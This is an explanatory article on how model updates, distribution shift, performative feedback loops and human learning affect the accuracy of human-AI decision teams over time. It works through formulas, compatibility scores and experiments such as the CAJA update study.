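# How Model Updates, Changing Inputs and Human Learning Affect Human-AI Team Performance over Time

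## How a human-AI team works and what can change

A human-AI team consists of a person and an AI system that gives advice or does some of the work. The person makes the decisions and is responsible for the result. Examples are a doctor who consults a program's estimate of a patient's risk before choosing a treatment, a loan officer who uses a credit model, and a programmer who uses a coding assistant. Team performance is the quality of the final decisions, not the accuracy of the model alone. It depends on how good the AI is, how good the person is, and whether the person knows which of the two to trust in each case.

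People acquire that knowledge by working with a system. The knowledge can go out of date if the developer updates the model or the cases that reach the team change. The person also changes, gaining or losing skill and forming habits. A team is stable if its performance stays within a stated range through these changes.

### One decision, step by step

In the simplest arrangement, which researchers call AI-advised decision making, the AI recommends and the person decides. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a four-step cycle, using the example of a doctor deciding whether to place a patient in a special but costly outpatient program. First, a case arrives, in this example a patient. Second, the AI makes a recommendation based on whether it predicts that the patient will soon be back in hospital. Third, the doctor accepts or overrides the recommendation.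 Fourth, the outcome provides feedback, which depends on the doctor's choice, what the best choice would have been, and the resources used, such as the doctor's time.

The fourth step does not always happen. If the doctor enrols a patient who then stays well, nobody can tell whether the patient would have stayed well anyway. A person who rarely finds out how her decisions turned out has little information to correct her understanding of the AI.

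### Error boundaries, mental models and reliance

The error boundary separates the inputs a model handles correctly from those it gets wrong. It differs from the decision boundary, which separates inputs to which the model gives different answers. Bansal and colleagues express the error boundary as a function that takes an input and the model's output and returns "true" if the output is correct. A hypothetical readmission model might be wrong about every young patient with low blood pressure and right about everyone else.

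The user's mental model is her set of beliefs about where the AI's error boundary lies. Like the boundary itself, it is a function from cases to "true" or "false", but it uses only the information available to her, which may differ from the AI's. A doctor may know that a patient does not take his medication, which the electronic record does not show, while the AI may have the latest trends in his physiological measurements. If the AI's errors depend on something the doctor cannot observe, they look random to her, and experience will not teach her a clear rule for predicting them. Experiments show that people learn error boundaries with practice, and that they learn simple ones most easily. A wrong mental model harms the team because it leads the person to accept wrong advice or reject correct advice.

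Reliance is how often the user follows the AI's answer in a given kind of case. It is hard to measure because a user may give the same answer as the AI without having followed it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore considers only cases in which the user's first answer differs from the AI's. If the user was right and the AI wrong, keeping her answer is correct self-reliance and switching is over-reliance. If she was wrong and the AI right, switching is correct reliance on the AI and keeping her answer is incorrect self-reliance.

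Team accuracy cannot replace these counts. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that the same gain in accuracy can come from telling good advice from bad or simply from taking more of the good advice. In their experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. People followed the advice more often when the display showed that the two assessments agreed, although the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not they agreed. Users can therefore rely on advice more without knowing the error boundary any better.

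### Why team performance differs from model accuracy

An accurate model does not guarantee an accurate team. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of the radiologists on a standard measure of how well a reader separates sick from healthy patients. But seeing the AI's output did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, because they gave it too little weight.

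Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled over 100 studies and found that human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the human and the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Combinations did better than the stronger party when that was the human, and worse when it was the AI. Most of the systems studied predate generative AI, but *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating successor from the same group, found a similar pattern. Across 1,955 comparisons, combinations did better than humans alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, combinations did worse than the better of the two by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. Results vary a great deal between studies, so these averages don't predict how a particular team will do.

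Much of the shortfall comes from the third step of the cycle. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection. When the AI contradicted them, people adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right, and gave up their own correct answer in 20% of the cases where it was wrong. They had some ability to tell good corrections from bad ones, though not much, and a strong tendency to keep their own answer.

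### A formula for team accuracy

A single line of bookkeeping ties these quantities together:

**team accuracy = sum over kinds of case of p × [r × a + (1 − r) × h]**

For each kind of case, p is its share of all cases, r is the user's reliance on the AI, a is the AI's accuracy and h is the user's own accuracy. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) analyse the same expression in terms of losses in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, with a weight on the user's judgement in place of 1 − r.

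Suppose that 80% of cases are routine and 20% are unusual. On routine cases, the AI is right 95% of the time and the person 85%, and the person always follows the AI (r = 1). On unusual cases, the AI is right 60% of the time and the person still 85%, and the person always overrides the AI (r = 0). The AI's overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88, and the person's is 0.85. The team's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.93, higher than either alone.

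This user relies on whichever party is better in each kind of case. Under the assumptions of Donahue and colleagues, no rule does better, but they doubt that real people achieve it. They also show that teams with the same averages can perform very differently. In two of their scenarios, the human's average loss is 0.75, the algorithm's is 0.50, and the human's judgement carries half the weight overall. The combined loss is 0.79 if she trusts herself mainly in cases where she is worse than the algorithm, and 0.53 if she does so mainly where she is better.

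The formula is a simplification. Within one kind of case it treats the user as equally likely to follow right and wrong advice. Berger and colleagues separate the two, with a hit rate (HR) for following right advice and a false alarm rate (FAR) for following wrong advice. For choices between two answers, and assuming that the person and the AI err independently, they get

h × a + h × (1 − a) × (1 − FAR) + (1 − h) × a × HR.

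If HR and FAR both equal r, the formula simplifies to r × a + (1 − r) × h. The team in the example scores 0.93 when the user knows exactly which cases are unusual. If the user instead has the average rates from the ten datasets (0.34 and 0.20) for both kinds of case, the team scores 0.87, slightly below the model working alone.

The formula also leaves out effort and the consequences of mistakes. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) includes both in its measure of the team's utility: a right decision adds 1, a wrong one subtracts β, and working the case out oneself subtracts λ. A rational user then accepts the advice whenever the AI's stated confidence is at least the user's own accuracy minus λ/(1 + β). With an accuracy of 0.85, β = 1 and λ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.75, so it can make sense to follow an AI that is somewhat less reliable than the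 user. In this model the AI's accuracy matters only in the region where the user accepts its advice, so a less accurate AI can be the better teammate. There is weaker evidence that models should be trained on this basis. When the researchers trained classifiers to improve the team's utility, expected utility rose on most datasets, but utility calculated from simulated decisions fell on all four real-world ones.

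Lastly, the formula covers only two responses, accept and override. A programmer who edits code that an AI assistant drafted does neither, and the result may be better than what the programmer or the assistant would have produced alone.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives. The main types differ in which aspect of the data distribution changes.

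In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input does not. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives the example of a hospital in a historically poorer district that wealthier people move into. The patients now have health profiles that were scarce in the training data, but the same findings still call for the same diagnosis. This changes p in the formula. Covariate shift can also lower a if the inputs change within a kind of case, for example through new imaging protocols or equipment updates. *CheXstray* (2022), a study of drift in medical imaging, lists both among the common causes of drift.

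In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes. Before 2020, a fever and a dry cough pointed to a familiar respiratory infection; a few months into the COVID-19 pandemic, the same symptoms could indicate a new disease with a different course. This lowers a even if the mix of patients stays the same, and it may also lower h if the doctor's knowledge is out of date. Concept drift rarely occurs alone. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* cites the pandemic's effect on models of hospital census (the number of inpatients) as concept drift, but the mix of patients also changed, since people with milder illness used hospitals less.

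A third type, prior probability shift, is a change in how common each answer is, such as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same.

The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" more broadly, for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and answers, including all three types. The narrower meanings are more useful for tracking a team over time, because covariate shift can be detected from the inputs alone, whereas concept drift can be detected only once somebody learns the right answers.

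### What each change does to the team

Updates change a, shifts change p or a, and human learning changes r and h. The table applies each to the example.

| Situation | Team calculation | Model alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Update, user's reliance unchanged | 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Update, after the user has relearned | 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
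| Unusual cases double, user recognises them all | 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Unusual cases double, added ones pass as routine | 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Person's own accuracy falls to 0.75 | 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The update lowers the AI's accuracy on routine cases from 0.95 to 0.90 and raises it on unusual ones from 0.60 to 0.95. The model's overall accuracy rises by three percentage points, but the team's falls by four, because the new errors occur in cases where the user follows the AI and the gains occur where she ignores it. During the relearning period, the time in which her mental model is out of date, she keeps overriding advice that is now better than her own judgement. Once she stops, the team recovers two of the four points. It does not recover the other two because she was already making up for the old model's errors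 on unusual cases, so the improvement there adds less to the team's accuracy than to the model's own. Researchers therefore also track an update's compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right.

A change in the cases can lower the team's accuracy even if neither the user nor the AI changes. If unusual cases double to 40% and the user spots every one, accuracy falls to 0.91, only because fewer cases are easy for the AI. If the added cases look routine to her, she follows the AI on them even though it is right only 60% of the time, and accuracy falls to 0.86. The five-point difference arises because her mental model of the AI no longer fits the cases.

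The fall in the person's own accuracy is the hardest of the three to notice. In the last row, deskilling (the loss of unaided ability after working with AI) lowers her accuracy by ten points but the team's score by only two, because she decides only a fifth of the cases herself. A person's reliance on the AI can also change. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who grows cautious after a coding assistant makes mistakes and relaxes again once it proves reliable. If the user in the example began following the AI on unusual cases too, the team would score 0.88, the same as the model alone.

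Outside a worked example, these changes rarely happen one at a time. Hatherley notes that updating the model is a standard remedy for distribution shift, so a change in the cases often leads to a change in the model, which the user then has to relearn. Lost skill also does more harm when the cases change. If unusual cases double after the person's accuracy has fallen to 0.75, the team scores 0.87 even if she recognises every one of them, compared with 0.91 if she had kept her skill.

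## Theory: compatible updates and feedback between people and models

Researchers have developed ways to measure how much of what a user knows about a model becomes obsolete after an update. They have also studied a slower effect, in which an old model's errors can pass into a new one because developers often train the new model on data that people produced with the old model's help.

### Local and global compatibility

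Software engineers call an update backward compatible if programs written for the old version still run on the new one. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to people, with the user's mental model in place of the old programs. A shorter workshop version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), sets out the definitions.

Call the old model h₁ and the new one h₂. Let m(x) be true if the user trusts the AI on case x, and let A(x, u) be true if u is the right action for that case. An update is locally compatible with the user's mental model if

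**for every x: m(x) and A(x, h₁(x)) together imply A(x, h₂(x)).**

Wherever the user trusts the AI and the old model was right, the new model must be right too. A globally compatible update has to meet this condition on every case, including those where the user does not trust the AI:

**for every x: A(x, h₁(x)) implies A(x, h₂(x)).**

Local compatibility depends on the person. If two doctors trust the same model on different patients, an update can be compatible for one doctor but not the other. A developer with many users may be unable to track each user's mental model or give each user a different version. The developer can then fall back on global compatibility, which is stricter because a globally compatible update is locally compatible with any mental model.

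A globally compatible update cannot lower the team's accuracy if the user decides whether to follow the AI by the kind of case, not by the answer itself, and keeps the same habits after the update. Where she follows the AI, every right answer stays right, and where she overrides it, its answer makes no difference. If she instead judges the answer itself, she may accept an error she used to catch when the new model replaces an absurd mistake with a plausible one, even though no right answer has turned wrong. The definitions also require that someone can tell which action is right, which is harder for a drafted letter than for a readmission forecast.

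Real updates rarely meet the global standard in full, so Bansal and colleagues use the compatibility score:

**C = cases that both models get right ÷ cases that the old model gets right**

By the formula, C is 1 if the update introduces no new errors and 0 only if the new model fails on every case that the old one got right. The workshop paper mistakenly states that C is 0 if all the errors are new. Its example of a doctor and a readmission model shows the difference between the two conditions for 0.

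### The readmission example

The doctor in the example has worked for a year with an AI that predicts readmissions with 95% accuracy, and she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. Suppose there are 1,000 patients. The old model is wrong about 50, all of whom the doctor always checks herself. The new model is wrong about 20, all of them elderly patients on whom she trusts the AI.

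| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 930 | 20 | 950 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

The compatibility score is 930/950 = 0.979. The 20 patients in the top row are negative flips, which the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The term comes from *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020). The 50 patients below them are positive flips, where the new model corrects an old error.

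With a₁ and a₂ for the two models' accuracies, and everything expressed as a share of all cases, the table gives

a₁ = both right + negative flips,
a₂ = both right + positive flips,

and subtracting the first line from the second gives

**a₂ − a₁ = positive flips − negative flips.**

Here the gain is 5% − 2% = 3%. The same gain could come from 23% positive and 20% negative flips, which would leave the user with far more to relearn. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these updates. Dividing the first line by a₁ also gives C = 1 − (negative flips ÷ a₁).

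The effect on the team depends on what the doctor does and how good her own checks are. The next table gives the expected number of correct decisions per 1,000 patients.

| | Model alone | Team, if her checks are always right | Team, if her checks are right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 950 | 1,000 | 992.5 |
| New model, her habits unchanged | 980 | 980 | 972.5 |
| New model, after she has relearned | 980 | 1,000 | 997 |

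While her habits stay the same, 20 errors per 1,000 patients go uncorrected because she does not check those patients. Once she has relearned the error boundary, she checks the 20 elderly patients and leaves the other 50 to the AI. If her checks are always right, the team's accuracy returns to where it was before the update, and the only benefit is that she makes 30 fewer checks. If her checks are right 85% of the time, the team makes 4.5 more correct decisions per 1,000 than before the update, a gain of 0.45 percentage points compared with the model's gain of three.

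### Why a high score can hide harm

A score of 0.979 looks reassuring. In fact it is the lowest score that two models with these accuracies can have. The new model's errors make up a share 1 − a₂ of all cases. In the worst update, every one of them falls on a case that the old model got right, which leaves a₁ − (1 − a₂) = a₁ + a₂ − 1 as the share that both get right. Dividing by a₁ gives the minimum:

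**lowest possible C = (a₁ + a₂ − 1) ÷ a₁**

(or 0, if the two accuracies add up to less than 1). For 0.95 and 0.98, this is 0.93/0.95 = 0.979. In that case, all the errors the doctor now faces are new to her, but C does not reflect this. For models with accuracies of 0.70 and 0.75, the minimum is 0.643. C has a narrower range when the models are more accurate, so 0.979 may be a good score for one update and the worst possible for another.

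Two other measures partly correct for this. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) were concerned that C may be high for a nearly perfect model even if most of its errors are new, so *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* also reports the share of the new model's errors that the old model made too, which is 0 out of 20 in the example. Yan and colleagues divide the number of negative flips by the number that would occur if the two models erred independently, a₁ × (1 − a₂). Independent errors would produce 19 negative flips per 1,000 patients here, and the actual number is 20, so the new errors overlap with the old ones slightly less than chance would predict.

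Neither measure includes the user's trust, m(x). Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients are elderly and that all 20 new errors fall among them. C is then 80/100 = 0.80 for elderly patients and 1 for everyone else, and the doctor accepts wrong advice on one elderly patient in five. Now suppose instead that she is cautious and also checks 100 patients on whom the old model was right, and that the 20 new errors fall among those. The overall score is again 0.979, but she accepts no wrong advice. To tell these updates apart, the developer has to calculate C separately for the kinds of cases in which users follow the AI, which requires records of what users do as well as test cases.

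The harm can be concentrated in the same way when software, rather than a person, uses the model's output. Srivastava and colleagues imagine a finance department that looks for fraudulent receipts by reading them with a text-recognition model and checking the company names against a blacklist, which includes "G00gle llc." with two zeros. An update makes the model more accurate overall, but it now reads zeros as the letter O. It therefore reads the forged name as "Google llc.", which is not on the blacklist, and the receipt gets through.

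Developers can raise C by penalising new mistakes during training. But *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) notes that a heavier penalty is likely to reduce accuracy, because it pulls the new model's predictions towards the old model's.

### How long an update takes to pay for itself

An update that eventually improves a team's accuracy may still cause a net loss if the next one arrives too soon. Suppose that relearning takes 200 cases, and that the team's accuracy during that time is 4 percentage points below its old level. The team then makes 200 × 0.04 = 8 fewer correct decisions than it would have made without the update. If accuracy then settles 1 point above the old level, the team gains one correct decision per 100 cases and needs 800 cases to make up the 8. The update breaks even 1,000 cases after its release.

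With an update every 500 cases, only 300 cases remain after each relearning period. In those 300 cases the team regains 3 of the 8 lost decisions, so it is still 5 behind when the next update restarts the process. If each version only swaps one set of errors for another, so that the team never rises more than 1 point above its original level, the team never makes up its losses.

The conclusion depends on that last condition. If the gains add up, so that the team settles 1 point higher after each version than after the one before, then after 1,500 cases it catches up with a team that never updated, and it is ahead from then on. It would still do slightly better if all three improvements came in one release, provided a large update takes no longer to relearn than a small one.

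In general, if a team performs d points worse during the L cases it takes to relearn the model and g points better afterward, the update breaks even after L × (1 + d/g) cases. For the doctor whose checks are right 85% of the time, d is 2 and g is 0.45, so the new model has to stay in place for about 5.4 times as long as she needs to relearn it. An update that leaves the team permanently worse off never breaks even.

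The figures of 200 cases, 4 points and 1 point are hypothetical. The constant loss is also a simplification, since people relearn gradually. If the loss shrank steadily from 4 points to 0 over the 200 cases, the team would lose 4 correct decisions in total and break even after 600 cases. The example assumes that an incompatible update lowers team performance, and Bansal and colleagues' 2019 user study found that it can.

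### Predictions that change what they predict

So far, we have assumed that the developer knows the right answers. In practice, the data for a new model are usually collected while the old model is in use and already affecting what people do.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its standard mathematical form. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where "I apologise" is performative because saying it is the act of apologising. In their example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant has a high risk of default and therefore charges her a high interest rate. The higher payments make her more likely to default.

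Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, these students graduate and the predictions turn out wrong. A readmission model has the same problem. Suppose the outpatient programme works well and the developer retrains the model on patients' outcomes without recording who was enrolled. The frail patients whom the doctor enrolled stayed well, so the new model rates such patients as low-risk and stops recommending them for the programme. Without it, they return to hospital, and the next version of the model recommends them again. Including enrolment as an input would help. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest a similar fix for the bank, which could predict default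 at a given interest rate.

In the terms used for distribution shift, the model here causes the shift itself. Perdomo and colleagues write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises once that model is in use. They distinguish two goals:

- A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that it has brought about. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
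- A model is performatively optimal if its average loss on the data that it brings about is the lowest that any model achieves on its own data.

Their example of a biased coin shows how the goals differ. For one type of case, the model predicts an outcome with probability 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.5 + μ + εθ, where ε is the strength of the feedback. For the other type, the signs of the terms after 0.5 are reversed. If μ and ε are both 0.2, the outcome occurs 70% of the time before anyone uses a model, so the first model predicts 70%. Once people act on that prediction, the frequency rises to 74%. A retrained model predicts 74%, which raises the frequency to 74.8%. With further retraining, the process settles at the stable model, which predicts 75% and produces a frequency of 75%.

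The optimal model predicts 83.3%, but the outcome then occurs only 76.7% of the time. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188), because its prediction pushes the outcome further from fifty-fifty, which makes it easier to predict. "Optimal" therefore means best for whoever measures the loss. For example, a bank could reduce its prediction error by making risky customers default more often.

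### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if the feedback is weak enough, specifically if ε < γ/β. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The smoothness β limits how sharply the slope of the loss responds to a change in the data or the parameters. (This β is not the cost of a wrong decision in the formula for team utility.) The strong convexity γ measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Under this condition, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is one half, ten retrainings cut the distance to less than a thousandth of its original size.

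The result no longer holds if any one of the conditions fails. In the simplest counterexample, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. No stable model exists, and retraining makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Navigation apps create a similar problem when many drivers follow the same advice. If an app learned only from the previous day's traffic and every driver followed its advice, each day it would send them all down the road that had been empty the day before.

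A stable model is also not necessarily a good one. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together if feedback is weak and the loss is strongly convex. In general, however, stable models can be far from optimal, so Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, developed methods for minimising the performative loss directly.

Research from 2026 has turned to strong feedback. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) reports that stable models still exist in this setting as long as the data respond continuously to the model, but finding them is PPAD-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) avoids this problem by looking for a stable mixture of several models instead of a single one. A mixture may suit a recommender system,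 but it is awkward for a human-AI team because users get advice from different models on different cases and so have no single error boundary to learn. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) gives a more favorable result for ordinary retraining. It finds that, in a least-squares model, retraining picks out the factors in the outcome that do not depend on the model, even if they are weaker than the model's own influence.

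Two assumptions make the theory hard to apply to people who work with an AI. One is that a small change in the model has only a small effect on the data. This may not always hold when a person oversees the model, according to a 2021 blog post, *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*. For example, it would fail if a single conspicuous mistake made a doctor stop consulting the tool. The other assumption is that the environment has no memory. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that, in the basic theory, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one ever deployed. This assumption fails when a user still relies on last month's error boundary or has lost skill over several years of AI use. Extensions with memory exist, but the convergence result above does not cover these cases.

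### Models that learn from assisted decisions

Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, adapt the theory to teams. In their model, the AI's predictions change the records but not the truth. For example, a prediction doesn't change which disease a patient has, but it may affect the diagnosis the doctor records in the patient's file.

In each round, a company deploys a model, and its staff make decisions with the model's help. Finding out the true answers would cost too much, so the company treats the decisions as correct and trains the next model to reproduce them. It deploys that model in the next round.

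Sühr and colleagues measure the quality of a solution by its closeness to the truth, which they call utility and which the company cannot observe. Their central tool is the collaborative characteristic function. It takes the quality u of a model and returns the quality of the decisions that people make with its help:

**Δ(u) = u + δ**

Here δ is how much people add to the model's quality, or subtract from it if δ is negative. If the next model perfectly reproduces the decisions people made with the current one, its quality is Δ(u). For example, people working with a model that solves 70% of cases might get 80% of decisions right. The next model then starts at 80%, and people working with it might reach 85%. At a stable point, people no longer add or subtract anything, so quality stays the same in all later rounds.

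If people never make any model's answers worse, quality never falls from one round to the next, and the process reaches a stable point after finitely many rounds. If they never improve on a model, quality never rises, and the process also settles at a stable point. If people improve on some models' answers and worsen others, the starting model affects whether quality rises or falls. For example, if people improve on models above 80% quality but are misled by models below it, quality will rise for a company that launches at 82% and fall for one that launches at 78%.

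The company cannot tell which of these is happening, because it scores each model by its agreement with staff decisions, and that agreement becomes perfect at every stable point, good or bad. Sühr and colleagues therefore advise companies to have outside experts confirm diagnoses or to follow up with patients, and at least to train only on decisions likely to be correct.

The result depends on how faithfully each model copies the decisions. If people add two points in every round but training loses three, quality falls by a point per round even though people always help. Imperfect copying can also improve quality. For instance, if training averages out people's random slips, the new model is better than the decisions it learned from. Sühr and colleagues show that the process still reaches a stable point if the imperfection always works in the same direction, but this point may differ from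 the one reached with perfect copying.

### The knapsack experiment

To see what such a function looks like for real people, Sühr and colleagues used the knapsack problem, because people find it hard and its best answer is known. Participants saw 18 items, each with a weight and a value, and had three minutes to choose the most valuable set that stayed within a weight limit. The score was the value of their choice as a percentage of the best possible value. Choosing items at random until the knapsack is full scores about 60%.

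The researchers recruited 1,408 people in the UK through the online platform Prolific and analysed data from 1,289, excluding those who reloaded the page or used the back button. Everyone solved ten problems. Some worked without AI and earned a bonus of 0, 2, 10 or 20 pence for each percentage point they scored above 70%. Others received the 10-pence bonus and saw suggestions from one of six models, whose average scores ranged from 72% to 92%.

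The bonuses made no measurable difference, with average scores between 88.6% and 90% whatever the pay. With AI help, the results at the two ends of the range were:

| Suggestions | Model alone | People with the model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (10-pence bonus) | – | 90.9% | – |
| Weakest model | 72% | 89.4% | about 17.5 points |
| Strongest model | 92% | 92.6% | about 0.5 points |

People using the weakest model scored much higher than the model itself, but no higher than they did without any AI, and perhaps slightly lower. The direct comparison is not statistically significant (p = 0.147), although a regression that adjusts for time spent finds a significant loss of 1.3 points. People's gain over the strongest model is too small to distinguish from zero (p = 0.46), and Sühr and colleagues interpret this as a stable point at about 92%. If the function has this shape, a company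 could launch a model that scores 72%, train its successor on human decisions that score 89%, and approach 92% within a few rounds.

Participants could have done even better by always submitting the higher-valued solution, since the screen showed the value of the AI's solution next to that of their own. Some submitted the lower-valued one, and this reduced their performance more as the models improved. People followed the better models more often, but when they didn't, their own solution was more often the worse one.

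The experiment measured only one part of the loop, since each participant saw suggestions from a single model and no model learned from participants' decisions. To save money, the researchers trained all six models on optimal solutions. Where the stable point lies also depends on the measure. If a solution counts only when it is exactly optimal, people improved significantly on all six models, and no stable point appears in the range tested. Comparing two solutions is also much easier in this task than in most jobs. A doctor has no number on the screen that shows whether her diagnosis or the AI's is closer to the truth, so people may correct weak models less reliably in medicine than they did here.

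The data stop at 92%, but the range above that matters most for current AI systems, which often outperform their users. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations tend to do worse than the AI alone when the AI is stronger, which suggests that δ is often negative in that range. If so, a company that retrained a very good model on its users' decisions would make it worse.

### An incompatible update inside the loop

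Sühr and colleagues let the function depend on the particular model as well as on its quality, because two equally good models can lead people to different decisions. But their theory assumes that people carry no habits over from one model to the next, so it has no relearning period after an update. The readmission example shows what can happen when people do have to relearn.

This example assumes that the doctor's checks are always right and that the developer trains each model on her decisions. With the old model, she corrects all 50 errors, so her decisions are 100% right, and a model that learned from them could be too. If the developer instead releases the 98% model, trained on other data, the doctor follows it on the 20 elderly patients it gets wrong. She still checks the 50 patients the old model got wrong, but the new model is right about them, so her decisions match the model's on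 all 1,000 patients. Scored against her decisions, the model will appear 100% accurate, and retraining on them will reproduce the same 20 errors. As long as she keeps checking only those 50 patients, the team's accuracy will stay at 98%, two percentage points lower than before the update.

To leave that point, the doctor has to discover that the AI is wrong about some elderly patients. She may learn about those it wrongly rated as low-risk, because they come back to the hospital, but she is unlikely to learn about those it wrongly recommended for the outpatient programme, because they will stay well.

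## Experiments on people whose AI is updated

To test whether incompatible updates harm teams, researchers have to change a model while people are using it, and few experiments have done so. The best known is the 2019 user study by Bansal and colleagues, who built a game for the purpose.

### The CAJA game

CAJA is a web-based game set on an assembly line. Objects that differ in features such as colour, shape and size arrive one at a time, and the player decides whether each is defective. An AI called Marvin recommends an answer. The player can accept it or press a "compute" button, which always gives the right answer but earns nothing.

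| | Marvin right | Marvin wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | +$0.04 | −$0.16 |
| Compute | 0 | 0 |

Bansal and colleagues generated the right answers at random, so nobody could learn to recognise a defective object. Players could only learn which kinds of objects Marvin got wrong. For example, Marvin might be wrong about every blue square and right about everything else.

Marvin starts out 80% accurate. Over 100 objects, a player who accepts every answer gains a total of $3.20 on the 80 that are right and loses $3.20 on the 20 that are wrong, so they earn nothing. A player who computes every answer also earns nothing. A player who knows the error boundary accepts the 80 right answers, computes the other 20 and earns $3.20. The score therefore measures the player's mental model fairly directly.

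### Learning where Marvin errs

*Beyond Accuracy* used the same game, without an update, to study how people learn an error boundary. On average, players' choices came closer to the best possible ones over the rounds, but individual progress could be uneven. One player, whose Marvin erred on small circles, first learned to compute small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. After learning about those, she made a mistake on a red one again. It took her about 45 rounds to work out that colour was irrelevant.

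Players scored higher when a single rule, such as "red and square", described Marvin's errors than when there were two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". Scores generally fell as the objects had more visible features, because players had more possible rules to consider. But scores rose when a feature was added to a single rule, because the errors became more specific. For example, there are fewer small red squares than red squares.

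The researchers also varied how reliably the rule predicted errors. In three versions, Marvin erred on 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule and on no others. The share of players who chose the best action rose towards 100% over time, though less predictable errors made the rule harder to learn. In the fourth version, Marvin erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that did not, and the share stayed close to 50%.

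The payoffs may partly explain that last result. On objects outside the rule, Marvin was right 85% of the time, so accepting earned an average of only one cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). Players who also computed those objects gave up very little, so they had less reason to work out the rule.

### The update at round 75

In the update study, each player labelled 150 objects. At round 75, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. They divided the players into three groups:

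- **Same error boundary.** Marvin's accuracy rose, but the rule that described its errors stayed the same.
- **Compatible error boundary.** The rule gained a third feature, so that errors on blue squares might shrink to errors on small blue squares. The update introduced no new errors.
- **Incompatible error boundary.** The new rule also had three features, but it included objects that Marvin used to get right.

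Compatible updates improved team performance. With the incompatible update, teams did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate model. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to players having to relearn the boundary. They don't separately discuss the group whose boundary stayed the same.

An example shows how much the payoffs contribute to this result. Suppose the old Marvin gets 20 blue squares wrong in every 100 objects. After a compatible update, it gets only 15 of them wrong. After an incompatible update, it gets all the blue squares right but 15 other objects wrong. The table gives the expected earnings per 100 rounds for a player who knows the old boundary perfectly.

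| | Habits unchanged | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| No update | $3.20 | – |
| Compatible update | $3.20 | $3.40 |
| Incompatible update | $0.20 | $3.40 |

If the player in the last row doesn't change her habits, she still computes the 20 blue squares and accepts the other 80 answers, 15 of which are now wrong. She gains $2.60 and loses $2.40, which leaves her with $0.20. If a mistake cost 4 cents instead of 16, she would earn $2.00. The update would still reduce her earnings, but by much less.

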